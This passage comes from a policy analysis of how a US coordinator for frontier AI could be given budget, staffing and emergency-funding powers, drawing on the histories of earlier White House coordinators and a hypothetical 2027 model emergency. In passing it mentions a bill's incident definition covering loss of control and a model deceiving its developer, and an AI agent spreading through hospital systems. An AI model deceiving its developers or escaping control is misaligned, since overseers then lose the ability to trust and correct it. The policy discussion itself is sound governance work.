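A coordinator modeled on the trade offices would not stop agencies from using their own legal powers. The 1979 trade plan left export controls with Commerce, and an AI law would probably do the same, so Lutnick could still have sent Anthropic his letter in June. The plan did require Commerce to consult the Trade Representative regularly on certain import duties and on any major rule to enforce them. A similar requirement to consult the coordinator before restricting an AI model would be worth including in an AI law.

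Another candidate is access to unreleased models and test results, which agencies badly want. CISA, for example, still lacked access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. If a coordinator had decided who got early access, CISA would have had an obvious person to ask. The coordinator could also attach conditions, such as giving the Energy Department's weapons experts early access if the department assigned five of them to test the model. This could get an agency to spend its own money on testing.

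But this control could do harm. If the Trade Representative shuts an agency out of a negotiation, the agency may lose a tariff cut, but a coordinator who withholds a test result could leave a hospital open to attack. A sensible law would guarantee every agency prompt warning of a danger and let the coordinator decide only who works with a model first. Companies would also need to agree, because they give CAISI their models voluntarily and may not want them shared across the government.

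A coordinator would come closest to the trade office's role in talks with other governments. The coordinator could lead negotiations on shared testing methods or on warning each other about AI incidents, and agencies that wanted something from Britain or Japan would have to take part. The State Department would probably object, as it had reason to in 1962. This influence would also be weaker if there were only one or two negotiations a year, because agencies would have little reason to attend.

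### Where the comparison fails

A trade agreement mostly changes tariffs and rules, which existing officials can apply, but most of what the government needs to do about frontier AI requires money in a budget. If a coordinator promised Britain that the United States would test every new model for help with biological weapons, Health and Human Services or CAISI would have to hire biologists to do the testing, and leading the talks would not give the coordinator a way to pay them.

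An exclusive function also attracts only the agencies that want what it offers. CISA wanted Mythos, so it would probably have accepted conditions to get it. An agency with little interest in AI could stay away, much as USAID stayed out of the TPCC's budget reviews. Health and Human Services could argue that its research grants have little to do with frontier AI, and the June order gave the department no specific task. The agencies that do the least about frontier AI would therefore be the hardest to reach this way, and may also be where a coordinator is most needed.

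Incident response leaves less time than a trade negotiation, which can usually wait while the committees spend weeks finding a position that twenty agencies accept. If an AI agent is spreading through hospital computers, CISA has to send people at once and pay them from money it already has. The coordinator's control over access to the developer could help CISA get answers quickly, but it couldn't supply the responders.

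## Founding an office by law or relying on the president

Congress put the Trade Representative in charge of trade talks, yet President Trump has given other officials leading roles in them. People who study White House offices often conclude that a coordinator's legal powers matter less than having the president's confidence. Four offices founded since 2001 provide a test of that claim.

| Coordinator | Founded by | Needs Senate confirmation? | Role in agency budgets |
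|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security, 2001 | Executive order | No | Certifies to OMB the funding levels it needs |
| Weapons of mass destruction, 2007 | Law | Yes | Oversees a coordinated budget |
| National Cyber Director, 2021 | Law | Yes | Tells agency heads whether their proposals fit the strategy |
| Pandemic preparedness, 2022 | Law | No | Consults OMB |

### Tom Ridge and homeland security

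President George W. Bush announced the homeland security office nine days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and gave it to Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania and a friend. Executive Order 13228 required Ridge to review agencies' homeland security budgets and to certify the funding levels he believed necessary before OMB's director sent the president the annual budget.

Ridge sent his certificate only to OMB, whereas the drug policy director reports to Congress on each agency. If OMB had overruled Ridge, nobody outside the White House would have known.

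Bush's fiscal 2003 budget requested $37.7 billion for homeland security, nearly twice the $19.5 billion of the year before. Ridge helped choose the priorities, but after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress would have approved large sums even if no one had certified the agencies' budgets.

Ridge did worse when he needed other officials to give something up. Late in 2001 he proposed combining several agencies that guarded the border from the Treasury, Justice, Transportation and other departments. The departments resisted, Bush did not overrule them, and the proposal failed.

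Six months later, Bush proposed a far larger merger himself. A handful of aides had planned it in secret, and most of the cabinet learned of it only shortly before the announcement in June 2002. Congress passed the law that November, and Ridge became the first secretary of a department made from 22 agencies. Bush had trusted Ridge throughout, but the border agencies moved into one department only after he chose to fight for the merger, and by then Congress was also pushing for a department.

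### A weapons post left unfilled

In August 2007 Congress created the position of coordinator to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists. The coordinator would advise the president, write a strategy and oversee a combined budget for programs that several departments ran separately. Both the coordinator and a deputy needed Senate confirmation.

The Bush administration had opposed the post and never nominated anyone. In 2009 President Obama gave much of its work to Gary Samore, a National Security Council aide who did not need confirmation. Samore helped organize the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, where leaders of 47 countries discussed how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. He got results because Obama cared about the subject. But Samore did not hold the office Congress had created, so he had no legal authority to oversee the budget. His successor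 in 2013 took on defense policy as well.

The 2007 law could not make a president nominate someone. A law creating a frontier AI coordinator could fail in the same way if the president preferred to give the job to an aide.

### The pandemic office

Congress founded the pandemic office in December 2022, after the government's slow response to Covid-19. The U.S. Code section *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* makes the office's director the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness and response. The director gives agencies "strategic direction" and may hire up to 25 people, but can borrow staff from an agency only if that agency's head agrees. The section lets the president choose the director and does not mention the Senate.

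The office worked reasonably well under President Biden. It had about 20 people and held regular meetings where agencies shared their plans for bird flu (Goodman, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*). It also mapped government-wide spending on drugs, vaccines and tests for dangerous diseases, which helped steer research toward bird flu, a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health. No one has made a similar map for frontier AI. The office did this work without any power over budgets, because agencies had reason to think the president wanted their help.

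The Trump administration inherited six of the office's staff, and all of them had left by the end of June 2025. News reports had named Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, as the new director, but according to Think Global Health, he worked for the National Security Council and resigned in July. The office then stood empty for about a year, although the law still required it.

In early July 2026 the White House brought in Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, on loan from the health department to lead its pandemic preparedness office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reported that she was the office's only employee. A White House spokesperson said that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were jointly handling pandemic work.

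In 2025 Trump signed an order against research that could make germs more dangerous that set deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for new guidelines. A year later the White House science office still hadn't released them. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving. The 2022 law requires the pandemic office to report to Congress every two years on biological threats, and by the law's timetable a report was due on June 29, 2026, days before Brenner arrived.

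### The National Cyber Director

In May 2018 John Bolton, then the national security adviser, closed the National Security Council's pandemic unit and abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator. Congress later responded by creating the pandemic and cyber offices by law.

The Senate confirmed the cyber office's first director, Chris Inglis, in June 2021, but Congress did not fund the office until that November, when it provided $21 million.

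#### What the budget review can do

The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, section 1500 of title 6, requires the director to review agencies' annual budget proposals and advise the agency heads on whether they fit the national cyber strategy. Agency heads don't have to change their proposals in response. The section does not require agencies to add missing items to their requests, as the drug control law does, or require the director to tell Congress. It also leaves every agency head's authority intact and bars the director from directing any intelligence "activity, resource, or operation", so the director cannot direct the NSA's intelligence budget.

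Inglis used this duty more effectively by working with OMB. In July 2022 he and OMB's director signed a memorandum telling agencies which cyber work to put first in their fiscal 2024 requests. The two offices would review the requests together, and OMB would send agencies the comments. Agencies had good reason to read them, because OMB would decide how much money to request from Congress. The two offices issued similar memoranda in the next two summers.

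The president's fiscal 2024 budget requested about $12.7 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies, more than the year before. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the memorandum, since the request also followed several damaging hacks of government and industry.

The review looks weaker when the president wants to cut spending. The fiscal 2027 budget proposed cutting about $360 million from CISA. If Sean Cairncross, then the cyber director, thought the cut contradicted the cyber strategy, the law required him to tell the Homeland Security Secretary but not Congress. There is no public sign that he objected.

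#### Leading on AI in May 2026

Cairncross had political connections that his predecessors lacked. Inglis and the next confirmed director, Harry Coker, had spent decades on digital security in the intelligence agencies, but Biden relied more on the cyber team at his National Security Council. Cairncross had little experience of cybersecurity but had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee. Jake Braun, a former acting deputy in the office, said Cairncross's "political juice" would go beyond the job's legal authority (Friedman, 2025, *Stakeholders see opportunity for Trump NCD nominee Cairncross to leverage connections*).

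That proved right at first. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House in April 2026, Cairncross got the job of coordinating the response because Trump and chief of staff Susie Wiles trusted him, according to POLITICO's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort to wrangle hyper-advanced AI*. He met AI executives and led the drafting of an executive order on advanced models.

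Agencies objected so strongly to the first draft that Cairncross's office had to start again. Some companies received a list of questions that included "What is the most effective role for the government?" Cairncross opened some meetings and then left them to his chief of staff, who, like him, had no technology background. POLITICO relied on anonymous officials and industry representatives for this account, and some of the officials may have wanted the job for their own agencies. The White House said Cairncross was doing excellent work.

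Cairncross was also short of staff. The president's budget would keep the office at 85 positions while cutting its funding by $3 million, according to Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI program at the University of Texas law school. But POLITICO reported that Cairncross had only about three dozen people, few of whom worked on policy. The office had nearly 100 people under Biden.

Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported Cairncross's dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on May 22, the day after Trump canceled the signing of the order. Tech Policy Press put both men with Wiles, against David Sacks, in the larger dispute. Sacks persuaded Trump by phone to cancel. According to Frazier, neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance.

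The order Trump signed in June names the National Cyber Director five times, each time as someone other officials must consult or work with. The White House put Treasury, rather than the director's office, in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, questioned whether the right offices would lead the policy, since much of the government's cyber expertise was in offices with only a consulting role.

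Cairncross still spoke for the White House on AI that autumn. On September 29, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) quoted him urging company leaders to watch how they used AI. Five days later, Trump announced that Jay Clayton would lead the Super Intelligence Force, and by late November Cairncross was leaving.

The president's trust got Cairncross the assignment, but it didn't give him experts, make agencies accept his drafts, or stop the president from listening to someone else.

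### Can a stronger law replace closeness?

John Costello and Mark Montgomery worked for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which proposed the national cyber director. In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (2021), they argue that the law alone cannot make the director effective, since it confers many duties but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". They write that Congress chose this deliberately because it usually leaves presidents free to use their advisers as they like. The chief of staff and the national security adviser have the most influence in the White House, and they get it from convention and their closeness to the president. Costello and Montgomery therefore wanted Biden to define the director's role, including in budget review, by executive order.

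But Costello and Montgomery also thought a law would give the country a permanent cyber leader whose post did not depend on a president's interest. The pandemic office is strong evidence against this. A law stops a national security adviser from abolishing an office, as Bolton did in 2018, but it doesn't stop the president from leaving it empty. Presidents have kept the cyber office open, but two leading advocates of its creation admitted in an article for the think tank FDD (2025) that it had fallen short of expectations, partly because of turf wars inside the White House.

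Frazier sees the same weakness as a reason to strengthen the law. He wants Congress to borrow the trade office's wording on primary responsibility and to let the cyber office make sure that agencies' rules don't contradict each other or the national cyber strategy. He also wants the office to have authority over cyber spending across the government. These changes wouldn't guarantee good policy, he writes, but they would make decisions depend less on personalities.

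The new wording probably would not have changed what happened in May, when Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser, phoned the president. DeBacker (2021) writes in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* that, under the executive branch's reading of the Constitution, Congress can't make a president take advice from a particular official or forbid him to take it from others. DeBacker, who has worked as a Justice Department lawyer, adds that courts have suggested the same. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, in effect concede this when they say that stability on AI will have to come from Congress while this White House makes policy by phone.

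Frazier's proposal on spending is more promising, because it deals with decisions that presidents seldom make themselves. A Health and Human Services request to hire five biologists to test AI models will probably never reach the president. A coordinator who can only claim the president's support has little influence over it, since the department may reasonably doubt that the president has heard of the request. A legal right to see the request early and attach an objection would work whether or not the president was paying attention.

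All three laws also gave their coordinators mostly advisory duties, so the four cases can't show what happens when Congress grants stronger powers. The Global AIDS Coordinator, who controlled the money, could make agencies cooperate without taking each dispute to the president. But the law behind that office didn't protect the program when Trump paused foreign aid in 2025. The claim that presidential confidence matters more than law seems right for advisory offices, and for any office whose work the president wants to stop. It is much weaker for a coordinator who controls the money and whose president has no strong view of the work.

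A modest law can also give a coordinator staffing authority that closeness to the president can't. Section 1500 lets the cyber director borrow staff from other agencies for up to three years without the usual reimbursement, if the agencies agree. A frontier AI coordinator would want the same clause to borrow weapons designers and biologists.

### What Senate confirmation changes

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires Senate confirmation for principal officers, but Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers without it. The Supreme Court treats people as officers if they hold a continuing post and exercise significant authority under federal law. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it held that patent judges could not make decisions that no Senate-confirmed official could review, because only a principal officer may have that power.

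Congress can choose whether to require Senate confirmation for a coordinator who only advises the president, because an adviser doesn't exercise the kind of authority that makes confirmation mandatory. It required confirmation for the cyber director but not for the pandemic director. If Congress let a frontier AI coordinator veto agencies' rules or set their budgets, subject only to the president, the coordinator would almost certainly be a principal officer and need Senate confirmation.

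#### What the official gains

Confirmation lets the president delegate powers to a coordinator, and DeBacker lists several that the cyber director could receive:

- approving the government's plans for responding to cyberattacks, which the law otherwise leaves to the president
- requiring companies to report foreign cyberattacks, under emergency economic powers
- using the Defense Production Act to put government contracts first in line or to demand information from industry
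- classifying information

Some powers the president can delegate would matter for frontier AI. In a 2023 order, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order in 2025. A future president could give that power directly to a Senate-confirmed coordinator, who could then require companies to report. Delegation strengthens the coordinator without a new law, but the president can take the power back at any time.

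Confirmation also gives a coordinator some standing with the committees that fund agencies. Ridge, who had not been confirmed, had none. In 2002 Robert Byrd and Ted Stevens, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked him to testify about the homeland security budget. The White House refused, saying he was a presidential adviser, and offered informal briefings instead. Ridge had certified the funding levels but couldn't defend them at a public hearing, and the refusal gave members of Congress another reason to want a homeland security department.

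#### What the president gives up

The first drawback is delay. Trump picked Cairncross in February 2025, and the Senate confirmed him on August 2. After Inglis left in February 2023, the office had no confirmed director until December. An acting official can fill a gap like this, generally for up to 210 days, or longer if the president has nominated someone. Trump avoided delay in October 2026 by giving the AI job to Clayton, who was already confirmed in another post.

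A confirmed official is also harder to keep away from Congress. Costello and Montgomery expected committees to routinely call the cyber director to testify. They didn't think this would damage the president's trust in the director, since the defense secretary also testifies and can still keep advice to the president confidential. DeBacker expected much less openness. The executive branch normally asks Congress to seek information from the agencies first, and it prefers giving briefings to handing over documents. Nominees often promise senators to answer questions, but the promise isn't legally binding.

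Clayton's two jobs make it harder to predict what he would tell Congress. The intelligence committees can question him about the budget he determines. But the executive branch claims extra protection for officials outside the White House when Congress asks about the advice they give the president, and Clayton could invoke it for much of his work on the task force. If senators asked why CAISI had received no more money, he might answer questions about intelligence spending but decline to discuss what he had told Trump. A law that made the frontier AI coordinator a separate confirmed post could also require an annual public report on agencies' budgets, which would give the coordinator less room to decline such questions.

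The president could still dismiss the coordinator of an office founded by law. The national cyber director and the Trade Representative both serve at the president's pleasure, so Senate confirmation can't protect a coordinator who disagrees with the White House.

Public access to records is another drawback, at least for the president. Costello and Montgomery thought the Freedom of Information Act broadly covered the cyber office, with exemptions for secrets and internal deliberations. DeBacker thought the act didn't apply, because courts have applied it to OMB, which has powers of its own, but not to White House units that only advise the president, such as the National Security Council. DeBacker's reading fits the court decisions better. If it is right, the public could probably use the act to request records from a frontier AI coordinator to whom Congress gave real power over budgets.

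## How each set of powers would work in an AI emergency

A coordinator's powers matter most when agencies need money in a hurry. The case that follows is hypothetical.

In April 2027, CAISI tests a new American model before its release and finds that it gives serious help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer agrees to hold it back. Other companies are probably a few months behind, though, and one of them may be abroad, so the government also has to prepare for a world where people can get such models. The coordinator wants $80 million of new work:

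- $40 million for CAISI, to test this model and the ones that follow it, including their safeguards
- $25 million for CISA, to help hospitals and utilities fix weaknesses the model can exploit
- $15 million for Health and Human Services, to hire biologists for the tests and to help companies that sell made-to-order DNA screen their customers

Commerce's $40 million is less than half a percent of what Congress gives the department in a year, but it is more than the $30 million in total that CAISI had received from its founding to March 2026. The CAISI figure comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump.

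Whoever the coordinator is, on the first day of an emergency Commerce can restrict the model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, and CISA can order civilian agencies to protect their systems. The rest of the response requires money.

### Eighteen months

By April 2027 the president's fiscal 2028 budget should already be with Congress, so an agency following the ordinary process would put the new work in its fiscal 2029 request. The money would arrive on October 1, 2028 at the earliest, 18 months after the test.

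METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Eighteen months is five doublings, a 32-fold increase. If models could do an eight-hour job in April 2027 and the trend held, their successors could do a 256-hour job, more than six weeks of full-time work, by the time the money came.

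That calculation extends a trend. It isn't a forecast, and it doesn't mean that models would be 32 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

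The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis with less certain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error of that size would put the multiple somewhere between 23 and 47.

It is less clear whether the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares it with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons Naam extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times what OpenAI found on its own staff's work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If ability on real tasks doubled only every nine months, the 18-month wait would bring a fourfold gain. Time horizons also come largely from software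 tasks and don't measure how much AI helps people work with pathogens.

Even a fourfold gain would probably leave CAISI using tests it designed for much weaker models. The argument for faster funding applies at either speed.

Under any of the designs below, the president has two quicker ways to get money. He can ask for a supplemental appropriation, or he can amend the fiscal 2028 request while Congress is still working on it. An amended request could bring money in October 2027 if Congress finished on time, but it seldom does, and a continuing resolution would delay the new work unless Congress wrote in an exception.

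The time Congress takes to approve emergency funding varies widely. The White House requested $2.5 billion for Covid-19 on February 24, 2020, and President Trump signed a law providing $8.3 billion eleven days later. In February 2016, President Obama requested $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress provided $1.1 billion in late September, after the summer mosquito season. Congress would probably take longer than eleven days to fund a response to a report about a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

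### The four designs side by side

The table assumes that the president neither opposes the coordinator nor takes up the matter personally.

| Coordinator | In a day | In a month | In a year | Who can refuse | What Congress must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with no legal powers | Call the agencies together | Whatever three secretaries agree to shift | A fiscal 2029 request, if OMB agrees | Each secretary, OMB | All new money |
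| Office that certifies budgets | Same as the adviser | Written demand for $80 million in fiscal 2029 | Agencies must have asked OMB for it | OMB, the president | All new money |
| Office with a joint budget and small transfers | Draft a transfer | A few million dollars | The full sum in the joint request | OMB (transfers), the president (budget) | Transfer power beforehand, then all new money |
| Office with a response fund | Commit money and notify Congress | Up to $80 million with the agencies | Fund nearly empty | OMB, unless the law limits its role | The fund beforehand, then a refill |

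### An adviser with no legal powers

Clayton's position as head of the Super Intelligence Force is close to an adviser's. On the first day of an emergency, an adviser can get CAISI's findings to CISA and the health department and ask both for staff.

The adviser then has to persuade three secretaries to take money from something else, halfway through the fiscal year. If Congress gave NIST's laboratories the $729.2 million that the president requested for fiscal 2027 and they spent it evenly, they would have about $365 million left in April. Giving CAISI $40 million would take 11 percent of that. Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have to stop other laboratory projects to provide it, and he might well offer $10 million instead.

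The health secretary could move the money more easily. Spending laws usually let the department transfer up to 1 percent of one account to another, as long as the receiving account grows by no more than 3 percent. An account of $500 million or more could therefore receive the full $15 million. CISA could also find some money in its existing accounts, although the administration has been trying to cut the agency.

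Recent spending laws have required Commerce to notify the appropriations committees at least 15 days before a shift of this size. The committees can't legally veto the change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overrule an agency only by passing a law. But agencies rarely go ahead over the committees' objections, because the committees write their next budget.

So within a month an adviser might get a quarter of the money, or none of it. Much depends on preparation. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends that the government write contingency plans for AI risk scenarios and rehearse them regularly with companies. Without any new law, an adviser could save weeks by having agencies draft staff-loan agreements and notices to Congress before any emergency, leaving the amounts blank.

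### An office that certifies budgets

Certification is designed for the annual budget, so it is hard to use in April, when the fiscal 2028 request is finished and agencies won't submit the next one until September.

A coordinator with the drug office's powers could demand in writing that the three departments add the $80 million to their fiscal 2029 requests, but OMB would probably trim it, as it did with certified drug budgets. The coordinator would not learn what the president was requesting until February 2028.

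In the first month, the drug office's most useful power would be its authority to approve large shifts of money. With it, the coordinator could stop a department from taking money from one AI program to fund another, but could not make the department fund anything.

Congress could improve on the drug law with an emergency clause. After a finding like CAISI's, the coordinator would have two weeks to review the request already before Congress and send the appropriations committees a revised figure. The committees would then have the figure in May 2027, while still writing the fiscal 2028 bills. The White House would dislike this, and OMB would correctly see it as a way around its decisions.

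### An office with a joint budget and limited transfers

Small transfers are useful in intelligence because the national program is so large. Frontier AI is a much smaller pool.

Suppose Congress created a joint frontier AI budget of $200 million, with $80 million of it at the Energy Department and the rest at CAISI, CISA and Health and Human Services. The last three need more money in April 2027, so only Energy can give any up. Under the 5 percent limit that applies to transfers of intelligence funds, the coordinator could take just under $4 million, about a twentieth of the sum needed. A higher limit would free more money, but the coordinator would soon be dismantling nuclear capability tests to pay for biological ones.

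A law could instead let the coordinator draw on the budgets of whole departments. Half a percent of Commerce's $11.1 billion is about $56 million, more than enough for CAISI. But a frontier AI official would then be taking money from weather forecasting or the census, and the appropriations committees seem very unlikely to agree to that.

The joint budget would help more over a year. In the autumn of 2027, the coordinator could put the full $80 million in the fiscal 2029 request and cut weaker projects to make room for some of it. No agency could quietly leave out its share, and any secretary who objected would have to appeal to the president. The money would still not arrive until October 2028.

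### An office with a response fund

Suppose Congress had put $100 million in a fund before the emergency. The money would be available until spent, and the coordinator could transfer it to any agency for work on frontier AI hazards. The fund would resemble the global AIDS account, except that its money would go unused until needed.

The coordinator could sign the transfers and notify Congress on the day of CAISI's report, but OMB would still have to apportion the money. If OMB had already approved a standing apportionment, or the law required OMB to follow the coordinator's instructions as it does for intelligence, apportionment might take a day. Otherwise OMB could delay the transfers for weeks without formally refusing them.

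Agencies can receive money faster than they can use it. CISA could add work to its existing contracts and might use most of its $25 million within a month or two. CAISI could not move that quickly. It had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026, by Mahmood's count, and was already struggling to keep up with requests from other agencies. It could quickly buy computing time and pay the Energy Department's laboratories for tests, but it would need months to hire people. Specialists are also reluctant to leave good jobs for posts that depend on one-time money. Mahmood points out that outside experts can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. That would help in the spring, although many of the best candidates would come from the companies whose models CAISI was testing.

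After a year the fund would hold about $20 million, and the coordinator would have to ask Congress to refill it. The continuing work would still need money in the agencies' regular budgets, so the coordinator would make the same fiscal 2029 request as the other three. The fund would pay for the work during the 18 months in between.

### How to design the fund

The government has tried several emergency funds, and their records suggest that the trigger matters as much as the amount.

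In its fiscal 2019 spending law, Congress created a reserve at the CDC for infectious disease outbreaks. The health secretary can use it when an emergency seems imminent. In early 2020 the department drew $105 million from it, weeks before Congress passed the first Covid law. A public health emergency fund that Congress had created decades earlier held about $57,000 when Zika arrived in 2016, because Congress had stopped putting money into it.

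CISA already has its own fund for responding to major cyber incidents. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $100 million for it over five years, and the homeland security secretary opens it by declaring that such an incident has happened or is about to. A test result fits that standard poorly, because no attack has happened and CAISI can't say which hospital will be attacked.

A frontier AI fund could easily have the same problem if its drafters borrowed a definition from the bills now in Congress. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). None of these has happened in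 the April case, so a fund tied to that definition could not release money until someone used the model to do damage.

The fund's trigger would work better if it depended on test results. CAISI and the coordinator could write down in advance which results count, and the fund would open when CAISI's director certified that a model had produced them and the coordinator agreed. Requiring both approvals would make it harder for either official to spend the fund at their own discretion. The main weakness is that the Commerce Secretary can replace CAISI's director.

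The White House also could not use a pocket rescission to cancel money that has no expiry date. But Congress tends to take back idle balances when it needs savings, and a $100 million fund that nobody had touched for three years would be an obvious target.

### Objections

OMB already decides what agencies may ask for and when they get their money, so an office that certifies or sets AI budgets would partly duplicate it. This objection is strongest against certification, which adds a second review of each request but leaves the decision with OMB. A response fund would duplicate very little, since OMB has no emergency fund of its own. The joint budget falls in between. It would take substantial work away from OMB's examiners, and OMB could reasonably ask why AI should be treated like intelligence when cybersecurity and pandemics aren't.

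Another complaint is that the sums are too small to justify an office. A reviewer would have to search budgets worth billions for items worth a few million, and a cabinet secretary has little reason to learn about any of them. This is true, but a secretary who barely notices $15 million won't fight hard against it, even if they won't fight for it either. The coordinator needs each item to have its own budget line, so that there is a record if anyone drops it. A joint budget or a fund would provide that automatically.

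A more serious worry is that agencies would relabel old work as AI work. CISA could use the $25 million to pay for software patching it would have done anyway and spend the savings elsewhere. The coordinator can make this harder by paying for named results, such as 300 hospitals checked by August, and by recording what each agency was spending beforehand. GAO could compare that record with the agency's spending a year later. These measures would catch crude cases, but not an agency that had planned to expand its AI work and held off when it learned the fund was coming.

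The White House could also misuse these powers. A coordinator who reports to the president could steer emergency money toward friendly states or press CAISI to find that a favored company's model was safe. The risk grows with the power each design grants, and it is greatest for the fund, which can pay out before anyone outside the executive branch has reviewed the spending. Moving the fund to a department wouldn't remove the risk, since the president can dismiss the secretary too. It would help to have written criteria for opening the fund, a rule that its money goes to federal agencies and never to AI companies, and automatic audits by an inspector general, though a determined president could still get around all three.

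Members of Congress have already run into the problem of secrecy. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a bipartisan group asked the department what standards and evidence it had used, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In an August letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), senators wrote that the voluntary review of models left many implementation questions open and that a rigorous process needed a public framework in law.

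An emergency fund could make this worse. Some of the April findings would have to stay classified, since a detailed account of how the model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous. But the amount, agencies and purpose of each transfer could be published safely. Congress could require the coordinator to publish those details within three days and give a classified briefing on the rest within ten. If the coordinator missed a deadline, the fund would close. The intelligence committees routinely get briefings like this, so the executive branch would struggle to argue that the rule was unworkable.

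### A stronger CAISI

CAISI ran the April test, so it would know about the danger first and wouldn't need anyone to explain it. Several proposals would build on this. Egan and colleagues want the government to make CAISI the interagency lead for AI risks, with a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council and regular reports to Congress. Mahmood would give it $50 million to $100 million a year and use it as a "technical strike team" that lends its expertise to other agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a dedicated national center. It describes CAISI's funding as precarious and its budget as about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

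In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Representative Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and authorize money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

If CAISI had been receiving its own $80 million a year, it would not have needed the $40 million in April. It would already have had staff in place, which no emergency fund can provide. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related point about a proposal to require CAISI testing before release. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead, so the requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to test on time.

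The proposals offer much less authority over other agencies' budgets. Mahmood's powers over other agencies are mostly to coordinate, receive confidential reports from companies and send senior officials a quarterly assessment. None of them would make Health and Human Services hire a biologist. Congress could give CAISI power over other agencies' AI budgets, but its director, a mid-level official at a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department, would then be telling two other cabinet departments what to spend. The Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee couldn't get its members to accept a budget review even with the Commerce Secretary as chair.

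CAISI could hold the fund, though. Agencies might accept money from it more readily than instructions.

### A new regulator

Congress has spent the autumn of 2026 on a different idea. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release.
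- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a license before release, with independent organizations doing the checking.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Trahan, also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate bill would put a testing program in the Energy Department (FedScoop, *Energy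 Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*).

On the first day, a regulator would do better than any of the four coordinators because it could stop the model under a law written for that purpose, and the company could see the grounds for the decision. Commerce's export letter in June 2026 was a poor substitute for such a law. If the developer in the April case had refused to hold its model back, the power to stop the model would have mattered more than the $80 million.

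SAFE would let a regulator issue halt orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress had passed it in January 2027, the safety standards would apply from about July 2028, nearly as long a wait as in the ordinary budget process.

A regulator also needs staff and money, which the bills provide unevenly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the bill's July version, which would have given nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position created by a single line in the definitions. The new office would have had 180 days to write its main regulations, with no authorized budget or special hiring powers. The draft Great American AI Act had given similar duties to CAISI, along with $100 million a year and permission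 to pay experts above the usual federal scale. The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, and its sponsors may still address these gaps.

Stopping one American model would not protect a hospital from a foreign model with the same abilities. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, gives the regulator a way to pay CISA or the Department of Health and Human Services to prepare.

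### Leaving it to OMB

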